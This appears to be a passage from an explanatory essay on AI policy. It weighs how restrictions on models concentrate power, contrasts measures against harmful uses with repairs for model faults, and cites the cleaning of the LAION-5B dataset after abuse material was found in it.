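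If only hosted models are available, a few developers gain power over what AI may do. Kapoor and colleagues add that many services come to depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then cause failures in every service that uses it. Strict testing requirements before release could also concentrate power if only large companies can afford to meet them.

How much a restriction concentrates power depends heavily on what it restricts. Removing an app that makes fake nude images of strangers gives no company much power over anyone, but forbidding the open release of all capable image models would give a handful of companies control over a technology that millions of people use. Kamachee and colleagues think developers and hosts can reduce the abuse substantially without such a ban.

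### Harmful uses and faults

When the harm comes from how a tool is used, the most useful measures keep the tool or an ability away from people who would abuse it. Removing purpose-built apps and adapters from stores, search results and hosting sites does this with little burden on others. Filtering a general model's training data burdens others more, but it also limits abuse by people who run the model at home.

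Faults, by contrast, usually call for repair. If a medical model gives worse advice to women, restricting access may be sensible until someone fixes it, but the lasting remedy is better data, testing and a corrected version. Openness can help here because outsiders can publish a fix, and a clinic that wants good advice will install it.

Researchers reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, and LAION released a cleaned version eight months later, in August 2024. Developers can train new models on the cleaned data, but models already trained on the original are still in circulation.
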